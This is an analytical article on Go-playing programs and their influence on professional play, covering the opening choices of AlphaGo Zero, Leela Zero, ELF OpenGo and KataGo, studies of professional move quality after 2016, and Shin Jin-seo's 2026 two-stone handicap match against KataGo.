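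AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the older version of AlphaGo is even harder to attribute to their different use of human data, because Zero's network also had two improvements that the older version lacked. In a separate experiment, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games. A newer type of layer raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one raised it by about another 600.

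The comparison with the human-trained network kept the design the same, but that network had no self-play training. DeepMind has not published a direct test, which would train two copies of the same program by self-play for the same time, one starting from random weights and the other from weights trained on human games.

The two programs also opened differently. The forum thread *AlphaGo joseki (Zero and Master)* collects corner sequences from their published games. In the match against Master, Zero never played on a 3-4 point (three lines from one edge and four from the other), although it sometimes did in self-play. It strongly favoured the 4-4 points. Master often played on the 3-4 points and quickly added a second stone to enclose the corner. According to 361points, Master usually answered a double approach by connecting its stones solidly, while Zero tended to play in contact with one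 of the approaching stones. Master played this contact move at least once, against the professional Jiang Weijie.

Enclosing a 3-4 corner is a traditional human opening, so Master's preference for it could come from the human games it first learned from. But Leela Zero, which never learned from human games, also moved towards the 3-4 points at one stage, so self-play alone can evidently produce a difference of this size. The thread also shows that Zero and Master agreed on a continuation after the 3-3 invasion. Both rated highly the same corner pattern, with differences only in two stones outside it.

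### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo

Programs that other teams trained from random play can show whether AlphaGo Zero's openings were peculiar to one training run. The best evidence comes from Leela Zero before May 2018, while it was still learning only from its own games. The 3-3 invasion was extremely rare in roughly the first third of the versions that 361points analysed, then suddenly became popular. The pattern with one player's stone on the 4-4 point and the other's on the 3-3 point became the most frequent, and at its peak it made up about 5% of the corner patterns in a version. The 12 most frequent patterns were all related to the invasion. The count ignored the order of moves, so some of these patterns may have begun with the 3-3 stone, but 361points judged from Leela Zero's games that most were invasions.

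Leela Zero also adopted the two-space enclosure, another AlphaGo favourite, in which the second stone stands two points away from the first. This enclosure seems to have replaced the one-space enclosure, which had been very popular in earlier versions. According to 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version*, Leela Zero had also found the reply to the 3-3 invasion that AlphaGo rated best. That reply was only the 24th most common pattern, while a simpler reply was 7th. Leela Zero had therefore reached several of AlphaGo's main opening ideas by itself, but did not play them with the same frequencies.

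Leela Zero stopped favoring the 3-3 invasion in May 2018, according to 361points' *Facebook ELF Influence On LeelaZero Opening Patterns*, which follows the program's versions up to 21 May. Early that month, volunteers began using ELF OpenGo's network alongside Leela Zero's. The ELF network won the first match between the two by 402 games to 29. On about 20 May, the invasion fell from the top of Leela Zero's list to tenth place, and in the next version it was twelfth. The knight's move approach, a traditional way to approach a 4-4 stone from the side, replaced it, and several old human variations came back with the approach.

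The analysis does not establish whether ELF caused the change. Wu reports that Leela Zero's training also used data from ELF, so an influence is plausible. For the same reason, agreement between ELF OpenGo and later versions of Leela Zero is weak evidence of independent discovery. Whatever the cause, a stronger version of a self-taught program moved closer to human practice in this part of the opening.

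ELF OpenGo's evaluations often differed from those of the other programs. In the forum thread *Learning Elfish*, Uberdude, a strong British amateur, compared the programs' estimates of Black's chances of winning from an empty board with a komi of 7.5 points. AlphaGo's teaching tool gave Black 46.7% and a version of Leela Zero gave 46.5%. The first version of ELF OpenGo gave 49.2%, slightly favoring White, while the next gave about 52%, favoring Black.

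The differences were larger after a few moves. When Black started on a 4-4 point and White answered on a 3-4 point in a neighbouring corner, ELF rated White's move as a mistake that lowered White's chance of winning by 8 percentage points, even after 50,000 simulations. AlphaGo's tool rated it as at most a minor mistake. In another opening, Black approached a 4-4 stone and White replied with a knight's move on the other side. This was the most common reply among professionals and the best move according to AlphaGo's tool. Leela Zero rated it within 1 point of its favourite, while ELF barely explored it and rated it 7 points worse than the best move. All three programs chose a 3-3 invasion as Black's next move, but only ELF rated the result as good for Black.

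The programs were more alike in their general priorities. Uberdude later reviewed many openings with Leela Zero and summarised its choices as a ranked list in *Leela Zero Opening Gospel*. The program first took empty corners, then approached or enclosed stones on the 3-4 points. Later it invaded or approached 4-4 stones, usually ranking the 3-3 invasion slightly above the approach. The list contains hardly any moves on the sides, which fits the old proverb "corners before sides".

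A reader using KataGo found an exception in one of the list's example positions. KataGo's first choice there was a pincer, a move that attacks an approaching stone from the other side, but the list did not include it. The pincer also had the best results of any reply in human games. This single position shows only that KataGo did not always follow Leela Zero's priorities.

Programs can choose different moves and still evaluate the position similarly. The forum thread *Comparison of AlphaGo Zero and Modern Zero Algorithms* describes an informal test of whether several later programs would find 40 moves that AlphaGo Zero had played. The programs included Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, KataGo and PhoenixGo, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes as a program by the Chinese company Tencent with AlphaGo Zero's architecture. There was one move that none of the programs found. When a participant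 put it on the board, Leela Zero rated it 0.3 percentage points better than its own choice.

Other participants objected that the test treated AlphaGo Zero's moves as the correct answers. AlphaGo Zero might also have searched much longer before choosing them, although nobody in the thread had confirmed this. Early in a game, many moves have almost the same value, so small differences in training can change which one a program ranks first. Having each program estimate the value of the others' top moves would be more informative. By that measure, Leela Zero and AlphaGo's teaching tool agreed fairly well in Uberdude's examples, but ELF OpenGo did not.

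Self-play can also leave a program with too little experience of an opening to evaluate it well. Mi Yuting's flying dagger is an extremely complex modern joseki named after a Chinese professional. In 2020, KataGo's developers also trained their experimental networks, which used some outside positions, to handle this joseki better. They warned that the networks might still handle it imperfectly. They thought the networks might be slightly weaker against earlier versions of KataGo, because part of their training had gone to shapes that those versions rarely played.

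## Whether professional Go play improved after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have made better opening moves since programs overtook them in 2016, at least as measured by such programs. Two research groups studied the improvement, one using games going back to 1950 and the other using games from the years around the release of the first strong public program. Both found that most of the improvement was early in the game. Researchers and players still disagree about how much of it comes from better judgement and how much from memorising corner sequences that the programs recommend.

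### Scoring 71 years of games

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from roughly 98,000 professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game because an earlier study by two of them had found little sign of learning after that point.

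KataGo was the judge. For each position it simulated 10,000 game patterns, chose its own move, and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The Decision Quality Index (DQI) of the human move is

DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

with both win rates in per cent. If KataGo's move wins 55% of the time and the human's wins 52%, the index is 100 − 3 = 97. A player who finds KataGo's move scores 100.

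A plain yearly average could rise because the same people played better or because different people were playing. The statistical model therefore has a fixed effect for each player, a constant that absorbs the player's usual level, and another for each year or month. Suppose one player's median index rises from 96 in 2014 to 97 in 2019, while a stronger player's rises from 97 to 98. The player effects account for the gap between them, and the year effect accounts for the 1-point rise. If the weaker player had retired and the stronger one had stayed at 97, the plain average would have risen, but the year effect would not. The year effect also includes anything else that changed for most players at the same time, such as time limits or training methods.

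The year effects, measured against 1950, stayed fairly flat until 2016 and then rose sharply, and the monthly effects showed the same pattern. Shin and colleagues had expected more progress in the first 66 years. The first ten moves were a small exception, as they seemed to get slightly better in the 1980s and then worse again. Shin and colleagues suggest that players may have found good openings without recognising their value.

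Opening fashions changed a good deal between 1950 and 2016, but the changes did not bring the average professional move closer to what KataGo would have played. The flat line therefore does not mean that professionals learned nothing about openings.

### Novel moves and their quality

Shin and colleagues also asked whether players had become more willing to try new sequences of moves. They defined a game's novel move as the first move that makes its sequence differ from every earlier game in the collection. If the first nine moves appear in an older game and the tenth creates a new sequence, move 10 is the novel move. The Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of the novel move, so this game would score 50, and games with an earlier novel move score higher.

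The index tends to fall over time because each new game has more earlier games it could repeat, but it rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. More than half of all novel moves come before move 10, and by move 21 about 99% of sequences are new.

To connect novelty with quality, Shin and colleagues fitted a regression to all the moves:

DQI = β₁ · After + β₂ · Novel + β₃ · (After × Novel) + player and move-number effects

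"After" is 1 for moves played after the programs arrived and 0 for earlier ones. "Novel" is 1 for the novel move of a game and 0 for every other move. The estimates were β₁ = 0.598, β₂ = −0.608 and β₃ = 0.515. Adding them gives the following values, in index points relative to an ordinary move before the programs arrived.

| Type of move | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
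| Novel moves | −0.608 | 0.505 | 1.113 |
| Novel moves compared with others | −0.608 | −0.093 | 0.515 |

Novel moves, meaning moves not found in earlier recorded games, improved almost twice as much as other moves but remained slightly worse. Playing one used to lower a player's win rate by about 0.6 percentage points compared with other moves, and now lowers it by about 0.09.

This supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title, that programs can improve decisions "by increasing novelty". Each game has only one novel move, about one in 60 of the moves in the sample. If novel moves had gained only as much as the others, the average gain over all moves would have been 0.598 instead of about 0.606, so the extra gain from novel moves directly explains little of the total.

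Novel moves could also explain some of the improvement indirectly. The regression treats only the first move that departs from previously recorded games as novel, and every move after it as ordinary. If an unusual idea on move 8 leads to better play until move 30, the benefit to those later moves is counted under "other moves".

The regression would give the same figures if novelty had no effect of its own. Players may have learned better moves from programs, and some of these moves were new because earlier generations had rejected them. Shin and colleagues leave to future research whether the programs increased novelty and whether novelty increased quality.

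### Memory for whole games and for corners

Players could score better on the index by memorising the programs' moves, without understanding the game better. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways and concluded that memorisation could not account for all of the improvement.

A competitive Go player who writes as tuesdaybornwhale disputed that conclusion in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025). The player argues that the tests measure memorisation of the whole board, as in chess, whereas Go players memorise joseki, the standard sequences for individual corners. In one of the player's own practice games, the position at move 7 did not appear in a database of 80,000 games, but up to move 36 both sides had played only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

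Almost every game is new by move 21, so Shin and colleagues reasoned that players could not have memorised the best moves from then on, and that any gains must come from better decisions. They found gains in moves 21 to 50 but report none for moves 51 to 60. This rules out the idea that players only recite complete openings, but they could still be relying on memorised corner sequences, because a new position can consist of four familiar corners. According to tuesdaybornwhale, experts at move 21 "still generally play the game entirely on autopilot".

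Another test excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* gives a match rate of over 37% for Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, though the two figures may cover different parts of the game. The other 60% of moves in the test also improved after 2016, so players cannot have gained only by copying KataGo's first choices. They may still have learned its second or third choices. According to tuesdaybornwhale, programs usually rate more than ten moves as practically equal in the early game, and strong players know many of them. Players may also have learned from Leela Zero or AlphaGo, whose first choices sometimes differed from KataGo's.

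Shin and colleagues then looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices. These replies had improved too, so players had probably not just memorized a single ideal line, which would not have told them how to reply. The result is weaker evidence against memorization in general, because players also learn the replies to common alternatives. In the example that Shin and colleagues use to explain the test, Black departs from KataGo's choice on the third move by taking a 4-4 point, and White takes the 4-4 point in the last empty corner, a reply that even a beginner would know.

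Two further tests examined the rise in novelty. In the first, the team counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and games still departed from previously recorded play earlier after 2016. In the second, the team had a program play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the collection, as if those games had taken place just before the programs arrived, so that a human move copied from them would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

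The inserted moves would fill about 10,000 games of 60 moves. A human game matches one of these only if every move is the same from the first, so the test can detect little besides the copying of complete openings. Two games with the same program-recommended sequence in one corner count as different if the players began differently in another corner. Memorizing new joseki could even raise the Novelty Index, since a new corner sequence makes the whole game new.

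The tests therefore rule out the crudest forms of memorisation but not the most plausible one. A better test would compare each corner, as well as the whole board, with earlier games and program recommendations, and then measure the quality of play where the corner itself was unfamiliar.

Memorising joseki, the standard corner sequences, can make someone a better player. Professionals did this long before AlphaGo, and a player who replaces a losing sequence with a fair one wins more games. But this is a narrower improvement than a better sense of the game. By tuesdaybornwhale's count, a player makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60 in a typical tournament game.

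### The release of Leela in 2017

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, compared play before and after a different event, the February 2017 update to the public program Leela. AlphaGo's victory in 2016 had given players some games to study, but DeepMind did not release the program. The Leela update added the kind of deep learning that AlphaGo used, and Choi and colleagues describe the updated version as the first public program stronger than the best human player. Leela Zero followed later that year.

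Researchers analysed the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 players. For each player in each game, they used the Go program Leela Zero to calculate the average difference in win rate between the player's 15 moves and the program's best moves.

Before the release, a professional's move was on average 2.47 percentage points worse than Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards, the gap was 0.756 percentage points smaller, or about 30%. The estimate includes fixed effects for player and opponent. Players also chose Leela Zero's first suggestion more often, although the rules forbid them to consult a program during a game.

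Professional players made fewer and smaller mistakes after AlphaGo. Choi and colleagues counted an error when a player's chance of winning dropped by at least 10 percentage points from one of their moves to the next. Errors became 34% less frequent, falling from about 0.16 to 0.11 per player in the first 30 moves. The largest single drop in a game shrank by 22%, from roughly 6.5 percentage points to 5.1.

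The improvement was gradual. In a version of the model that allows for a steady trend, players were about 0.15 percentage points above the old trend in the second quarter of 2017 and about 1.3 points above it by the end of 2019. One would expect a gradual rise if players needed time to study, but it also makes the starting date hard to identify. AlphaGo Master won its 60 online games against top professionals in January 2017, a month before the Leela update, and Leela Zero came out in October. Each of these events could have contributed.

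Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professional play after a 2015 release of Crazy Stone, an older program that was much weaker than professionals. This suggests that, to improve, players needed a program strong enough to correct them.

Players at all levels improved. The top tenth of players closed up to 45% of their gap to the program, and the weakest groups closed up to 49%. Because weaker players started further behind, the difference between them and the best players shrank.

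### New corner sequences and less variety

The same team's study of corner patterns is relevant to both memory and novelty. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board. After Leela's release, the most popular patterns quickly fell out of use. The pattern that then became most popular had almost never appeared before, and it soon made up 18.7% of all patterns.

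The combined share of the four most common patterns stayed between 8% and 13% for about 15 years, then rose to 37%. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all patterns, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

Professionals' play thus became less like past play and more uniform. Both changes are compatible with the rise in the Novelty Index, which compares whole-board positions in a game only with those in earlier games. For example, a game can count as new by move 8 because it contains a corner sequence that everybody has just started to play.

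Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on later parts of the game. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that players had prepared the patterns with a program. Faster play fits the memorisation account well, but it does not prove that players failed to understand the moves, since they may have thought them through before the game.

Top players changed the most. By 2021, the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns that players in the top tenth started, compared with 52.6% for players in the bottom tenth. The researchers argue that players have to work out for themselves why a move is good, because the programs don't explain it, and that stronger players are better at this. An equally simple explanation is that stronger players prepare more thoroughly.

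### The lack of an untreated group

Programs became available to almost all professionals within a few months, so there was no proper control group, and no records show how much each player used them. Simply comparing play from different years cannot separate the programs' effect from other changes in professional Go. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and both research groups tried to address it by comparing players who probably had more contact with programs to those who had less.

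After February 2017, the move quality of players then under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points more than that of older players. Before that date, the two groups had followed similar trends. Choi and colleagues argue that this comparison understates the programs' effect, because older players used them too.

Age could also bias the comparison in the other direction. A player who was 19 in 2015 was probably getting stronger anyway by 2019, while one who was 50 may have been declining. The similar paths before 2017 make age less likely to explain the whole difference, but they cover only about two years.

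The researchers also compared countries. Players in China and South Korea improved significantly more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was low. On Google's scale of search interest, China scored 100, South Korea 92 and Japan 4. AlphaGo had played no match in Japan, and one expert told the researchers that people there regard Go as an art form, which may have slowed the adoption of programs. But the three countries also have separate leagues and training systems, so the use of programs was not the only difference between them.

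Players doing military service are the closest thing to an untreated group in an earlier study by members of Shin's team. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) examines 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020, again using Leela Zero to evaluate them. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29. Players in service mostly live on a base, without a powerful computer, and can enter at most one tournament a month.

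Players outside the military improved significantly after Leela Zero's release in October 2017. For players in the military, only one month in the whole period differed significantly from the baseline. This is consistent with access to programs having caused the gains. However, players in the military also missed ordinary practice, discussion with colleagues and most tournaments. Their monthly figures come from few games, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

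Shin, Kim and Kim found little change in professional play in the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero. They concluded that players need to see a program's reasoning as well as its moves, because Leela Zero displays the candidate moves, the win rate of each and the expected continuation. But players could also use Leela Zero to analyze any position, whereas they had only a limited set of AlphaGo's games. The study therefore cannot separate the benefit of seeing the analysis from that of having unlimited examples.

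### Programs as judge and teacher

Both research groups measured the quality of play with the kind of program that players train with. Choi and colleagues used Leela Zero, the same program that the South Korean national team trained with. If a program overrates a certain joseki, players who adopt it will seem to improve without playing better, and earlier professionals who preferred another sequence will look worse than they were.

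Programs misjudge some positions. *Human games*, for example, describes a program that reliably beats KataGo, even at superhuman settings, by exploiting a known blind spot. Errors in different positions partly cancel in an average over millions of moves, but not if thousands of games contain the same misjudged opening.

The general result still deserves some trust because KataGo and Leela Zero are much stronger than any professional, so their evaluations should be right more often than human convention. Both programs' evaluations also indicate that play improved, but this is limited confirmation because both learned by self-play with similar methods and may share some errors.

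Choi and colleagues report game results, which do not depend on a program's judgement. Younger professionals won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjustment for rank and other factors, the increase was 2.4 percentage points. In a statistical analysis, the better quality of the younger players' first 30 moves accounted for about a fifth of this adjusted increase. So the index measures something that helps to win games, although the ageing of the two groups may also have affected their results.

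Games against programs could also help measure whether professionals have improved. Lantz reports in *go lives* that Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, which is equivalent to about one extra move at the beginning. The match shows how far the best human now trails a program, but it was the first of its kind, so nobody knows how a leading player of 2015 would have done.

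### How large the gain is and where it stops

An improvement of 0.6 or 0.76 percentage points per move is small, but Choi and colleagues argue that such improvements accumulate. Over a player's first 15 moves, 0.756 percentage points per move would add up to about 11 points. This total is only a rough guide, because win rates do not simply add, and a player gains no advantage over an opponent who has improved just as much.

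The gain is still small in terms of territory. On tuesdaybornwhale's computer, White's chance of winning from an empty board is 60% with a komi of 7.5 and 44% with a komi of 6.5, so one point of territory is worth about 16 percentage points at the start of a game. At that rate, the gain of 11 percentage points by move 30 is worth about 0.7 of a point. Leela Zero may convert points into win rates differently, but the gain is probably around one point or less, which can decide a close game between equal professionals.

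The more serious doubt is whether players improved after the opening. Games in Shin, Kim and Kim's study average 216 moves, and tuesdaybornwhale argues that the important decisions usually come after move 60. On this reading, players copied patterns from the programs but did not understand them well enough to play better later in the game.

Choi and colleagues' figures also show the effect fading as a game goes on. Younger players' extra improvement was 0.203 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. If every game lasted 180 moves, the figure for moves 31 to 180 would be about 0.02, a tenth of that for the first 30. The researchers suggest that programs help most in the opening because players face the most uncertainty there.

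However, the cut-off is later than tuesdaybornwhale assumes. Shin, Kim and Kim found gains in each player's first 50 moves, or roughly the first 100 moves of the game, but none in each player's moves 51 to 140. Joseki alone are unlikely to explain an improvement that lasts until move 100, because by then the fights in different parts of the board have usually begun to affect one another. The 2023 study by Shin and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this, because its reported gains stop at move 50 of the game.

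These studies measure quality by win rate, which may also hide progress in later play. As tuesdaybornwhale points out, the same loss of territory lowers the win rate less when one side is already far ahead. A player whose chance of winning is 10% cannot make a mistake of 15 percentage points. More games are lopsided towards the end, so an equal improvement in territory would look smaller there. This weakens tuesdaybornwhale's conclusion from the same data that players have stagnated after the opening. Measuring mistakes in points of territory, which KataGo can estimate, would reduce the problem.

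More recent research shows that professionals changed how they play beyond the corners. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another. For each position, the researchers added a stone at a random point, repeated this many times, and recorded how KataGo's predictions changed about who would own each group of stones and each contested area. They gave two areas a strong link if the predictions for both changed together. They then calculated the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which they call strategic tension. It is high when many areas are strongly connected.

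Tension over the first 200 moves of professional games increased between 1980 and 2026. It peaked from 2016 to 2019 and then stayed above its earlier level. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) studied more than four centuries of openings. According to Cerioli and colleagues, it found a similar pattern of rapid change soon after AlphaGo, followed by stability.

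The rise in tension began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues link the start to early programs such as Crazy Stone. Their only evidence is the timing, and Choi and colleagues found no gain in opening quality from Crazy Stone's 2015 release. Higher tension does not necessarily mean better play, since beginners' games have the highest tension of all human games. Cerioli and colleagues argue that beginners produce it through crowded local fights and professionals through coordination across the board.

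Cerioli and colleagues also counted mistakes that lost more than three points of territory, again using KataGo to evaluate the moves. They used 200 professional games from 2016 to 2026 and followed each one only until one player's chance of winning rose above 90%. Professionals made almost no such mistakes in the first 40 moves. The rate was 5% to 10% of moves between moves 80 and 150, and nearly 15% between moves 170 and 190. Over the whole game, professionals averaged 4.4%, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of programs.

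Most of the large errors therefore come in the part of the game where the other studies found the least improvement. The researchers mention complexity, tiredness and time pressure as possible reasons. They did not make the same count for games before 2016, so it is unknown whether professionals used to lose even more points there.

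## Go professionals ten years after AlphaGo

By 2026, Go professionals could hardly compete without studying with a program, usually KataGo. Their openings have grown more alike, and players disagree about whether this has made the game better. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap. The games show in more detail than the statistics what a leading player has learned from programs.

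### Training with KataGo

Shin begins each day by opening KataGo, which marks the move it rates highest with a blue spot. He rearranges the stones on the screen to work out why the program chose that move. Before a match, this study fills most of his waking hours. Michelle Kim reported these details in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2026, and Griffin's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026) reproduces her report almost word for word. Yangcheng Evening News's *The Third Go "Human–Machine War" Begins* (2026) puts Shin's time with AI at more than ten hours a day.

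Kim Chae-young, one of the leading women professionals, found that much of the intuition she had built up over the years was wrong. She describes learning from the program as developing a new gut feeling more than reasoning through each move.

Shin is nicknamed "Shintelligence" because he plays so much like a program. In a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (baduk is Korean for Go), his moves matched the program's choice 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players.

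These rates measure how often players' moves match the program's, which can happen without copying. ELF OpenGo's network matched about 46% of professional moves from years when players had no superhuman program to imitate. That is higher than Shin's rate, so the two studies presumably counted differently. They may, for example, have included different parts of the game or given the program different amounts of time to search. According to the league's figures, Shin agrees with the program more than other players do, but the figures don't measure how much of that agreement he learned from it.

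Professionals play most alike in the opening. Park Jeong-sang, a South Korean commentator, told Michelle Kim that players no longer use some moves that were once common sense. Many players say that the first 50 moves of a game are often the ones a program would suggest. Whole games still rarely repeat, but the same few corner patterns keep appearing. Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in 2021 that these openings were "very tiring and painful to watch".

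### Lee Sedol's complaint and wider access

Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, learned Go as an art. Griffin quotes him: "But if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." Lee had made the same comparison in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*.

Lee agrees that players have become stronger. *AI Has Advanced Since AlphaGo* (Jang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he compared the difference between himself and Shin to that between heaven and earth. He added that Go had shown how quickly people improve when they understand AI and learn from it. He objects to what players have given up for that strength, so evidence that they choose better moves cannot address his objection.

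Shin also writes in his book, excerpted in Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*, that the blue spot, the program's answer, is merely the correct move. He says a brilliant move has to go beyond the program's calculations, and he wants players to practise imagining such moves.

A program's answers can do more harm to amateurs than to professionals. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed about the match, thinks weaker players are now far too sure that a position has one right move. Morse learned by guessing what had gone wrong in a game and trying something else next time. He still studies this way, but now he can test a guess by playing it out against KataGo and seeing how the score changes. Before KataGo, he would probably have had to move to Asia to find enough strong players to ask.

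Training with programs may matter more for women than for men. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, explains that players used to train under top male players, and that the strongest practice games took place in male circles that women found hard to enter. Anyone with a computer can use a program. Kim Chae-young also used one to check the games of leading men, who had seemed invincible to her, and saw that they made mistakes.

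In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin. Two years later Kim, the only woman taking part, won the postseason playoffs of the Korean Go League. Griffin credits AI for women's rise in the rankings, but cites only these two careers as evidence and does not compare ratings over time.

Chess gives a reason for caution. In a forum thread about the magazine's report, Matovic (2026), *Article*, Uri Blass asked why chess had seen no similar narrowing of the gap between men and women, although chess players also train with strong programs. Another participant suggested that Go had been more closed to women, partly because students traditionally lived in a master's house. If so, programs helped by replacing teachers and practice partners whom women could not reach, and the effect should be smaller where access was already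 better.

### The terms of the match

Shin and KataGo played in a Seoul television studio on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. Shin took Black and placed two stones before KataGo's first move, which gave him one extra move. He also kept the advantage of starting first, because komi was half a point instead of the usual 7.5. Morse values the total handicap at 18 to 18.5 points, and Yangcheng Evening News's *Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats KataGo* (2026) puts it at about 17.

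Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move on four consumer graphics cards and could not compute during Shin's time. Shin could resign only if he was at least 30 points behind on the board or had lost a large group.

According to Morse, the organisers also left KataGo's handicap mode off. KataGo trains for this mode by playing games between copies of itself that run unequal numbers of simulations, such as 800 against 50. The copy that searches more learns to play aggressive moves that the other cannot refute in time. Without the mode, KataGo chooses moves as if its opponent could search as well as it does, so it is less likely to set difficult problems for a weaker player.

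Shin chose the two-stone handicap himself, although he had never beaten the program in practice with fewer than three stones. Other professionals had done badly with two. Morse estimates that FineArt, a program that plays professionals online, wins about 90% of its two-stone games, but those are casual games with a minute per move.

| Game | Moves | Result | Shin's loss from an 18.5-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
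| 1 | 245 | KataGo won by resignation | The whole lead |
| 2 | 299 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 14 points |
| 3 | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 7 points |

### The three games

On move 3 of game 1, KataGo approached a corner from three spaces away. Shin said afterwards that all his preparation was gone and that he had even wanted to ask for a restart. Morse thinks KataGo would almost never choose this move with handicap mode off. The search is slightly random, so the choice was possible, but he cannot explain it.

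Shin avoided fighting and made no clear mistake in the opening, but his lead slowly shrank. He made a small error at move 90, which KataGo exploited on the next move. Shin then had to try to kill a group of White stones in the centre, and saving a weak group is one of the things programs do best. The attack failed, and he later lost a large group of his own. He resigned after 245 moves, as Lee Bok-jin (2026) reports in *Ten Years After Lee Sedol*.

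According to Morse's account of Shin's post-game interview, Shin took the strange third move as a sign that KataGo was playing to exploit him rather than to find the best moves. He therefore defended too much at first and later felt obliged to attack too much.

*Ten Years After AlphaGo* (Jeong, 2026) reports that Shin spent more than a month preparing a strategy for game 2. He steered one corner into Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a complex joseki so long that it settles a large area of the board. Because Shin was already ahead, every settled area left KataGo less room to catch up.

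The corner went as planned, but in the middle game KataGo attacked, and for a while Shin thought he would lose. He survived the fight, played the endgame precisely and won after 4 hours and 50 minutes. Some people who analysed the fight at home, with more computing time than KataGo had, found moves that might have given it better chances.

In game 3, Shin avoided fights and played for territory (Seoul Shinmun, *"Human Victory" over the AI God of Go*, 2026). He told the newspaper *Busan Ilbo* that he felt confident before move 100 because the outlines of the territories no longer seemed likely to change much (Kim Eun-young, *Shin Jin-seo: "I Didn't Beat AI"*, 2026). Morse saw no outright mistakes in the game. He thought Shin deliberately gave up some points to simplify the position and protect the rest of his lead.

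### Sequences, principles and judgement

Human players can take at least three different things from a program, and the match tested them unequally.

Memorised sequences are the easiest borrowings from programs to recognise. Shin had learned the flying dagger's variations from KataGo, and in game 2 he played them against it. Morse explains that this worked because the sequence would be extremely hard for a human to work out during a game, and KataGo's calculations do not account for an opponent who already knows the answers. But memorisation helps only while the game follows a known sequence, and in game 1 KataGo's second move was already outside Shin's preparation.

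General principles apply to positions a player has never seen. Morse's main example is that a joseki can be left unfinished. Players used to complete many of these standard sequences, or at least had to know them to the end. Programs showed that either side may break off at almost any point if a move elsewhere is worth more, and may mix moves from several patterns so that the opponent's standard replies no longer fit together. AlphaGo Master did this early on when it invaded at the 3-3 point and left out some of the textbook exchanges. Morse believes that professionals now memorise fewer exact sequences and more such principles.

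Nam is less optimistic. She thinks even the best players can imitate programs' moves but have not worked out the principles behind them. Both opinions can be right if players understand the principles only partly. For example, a player may know that a corner can be left unfinished but not when to leave it, because that depends on the value of everything else on the board.

Morse thinks Shin calculated sequences better than KataGo in all three games, but had trouble judging the resulting positions. At the end of a calculation, Shin might have to decide which of two very different positions put him 7 points ahead and which put him 9. KataGo's network estimates the score of each directly. If this one teacher's opinion of three games is right, the program's advantage came from its value estimate rather than its ability to look ahead.

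Lee Sedol pointed to a similar difference when he tried another Go program in March 2026. The program let a group of its stones die and got a position with much greater potential elsewhere. According to Digital Today, Lee said a human would not have given up those stones.

Game 3 is the best evidence that Shin's judgement is good, because he gave up only 7 points in 110 moves, or about 0.06 points per move. But he also kept the position simple, which made it easier to judge, so this one game does not settle whether tuesdaybornwhale is right to doubt that professionals understand Go better than before.

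The commentary site Live in the Future says that Shin became famous for playing like a program and came back by doing the opposite. Game 2 does not fit this explanation well, because he got a good start from a joseki he had learned from KataGo. After game 1, Shin himself blamed his lost preparation and his state of mind. He has criticised imitation more generally, telling *Busan Ilbo* that AI is something to understand, not imitate. Seoul Shinmun's *The Future of AI and Humans Depends on "Coexistence"* (2026) reports that in August he recommended using AI to study opponents and find weaknesses, and warned against merely memorising blue spots.

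### Why the win does not close the gap

The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* didn't mention the handicap, but Shin told *Busan Ilbo* that he did not think of himself as having won. He said that in a game without a handicap, a human could hardly hold out even when playing as well as possible.

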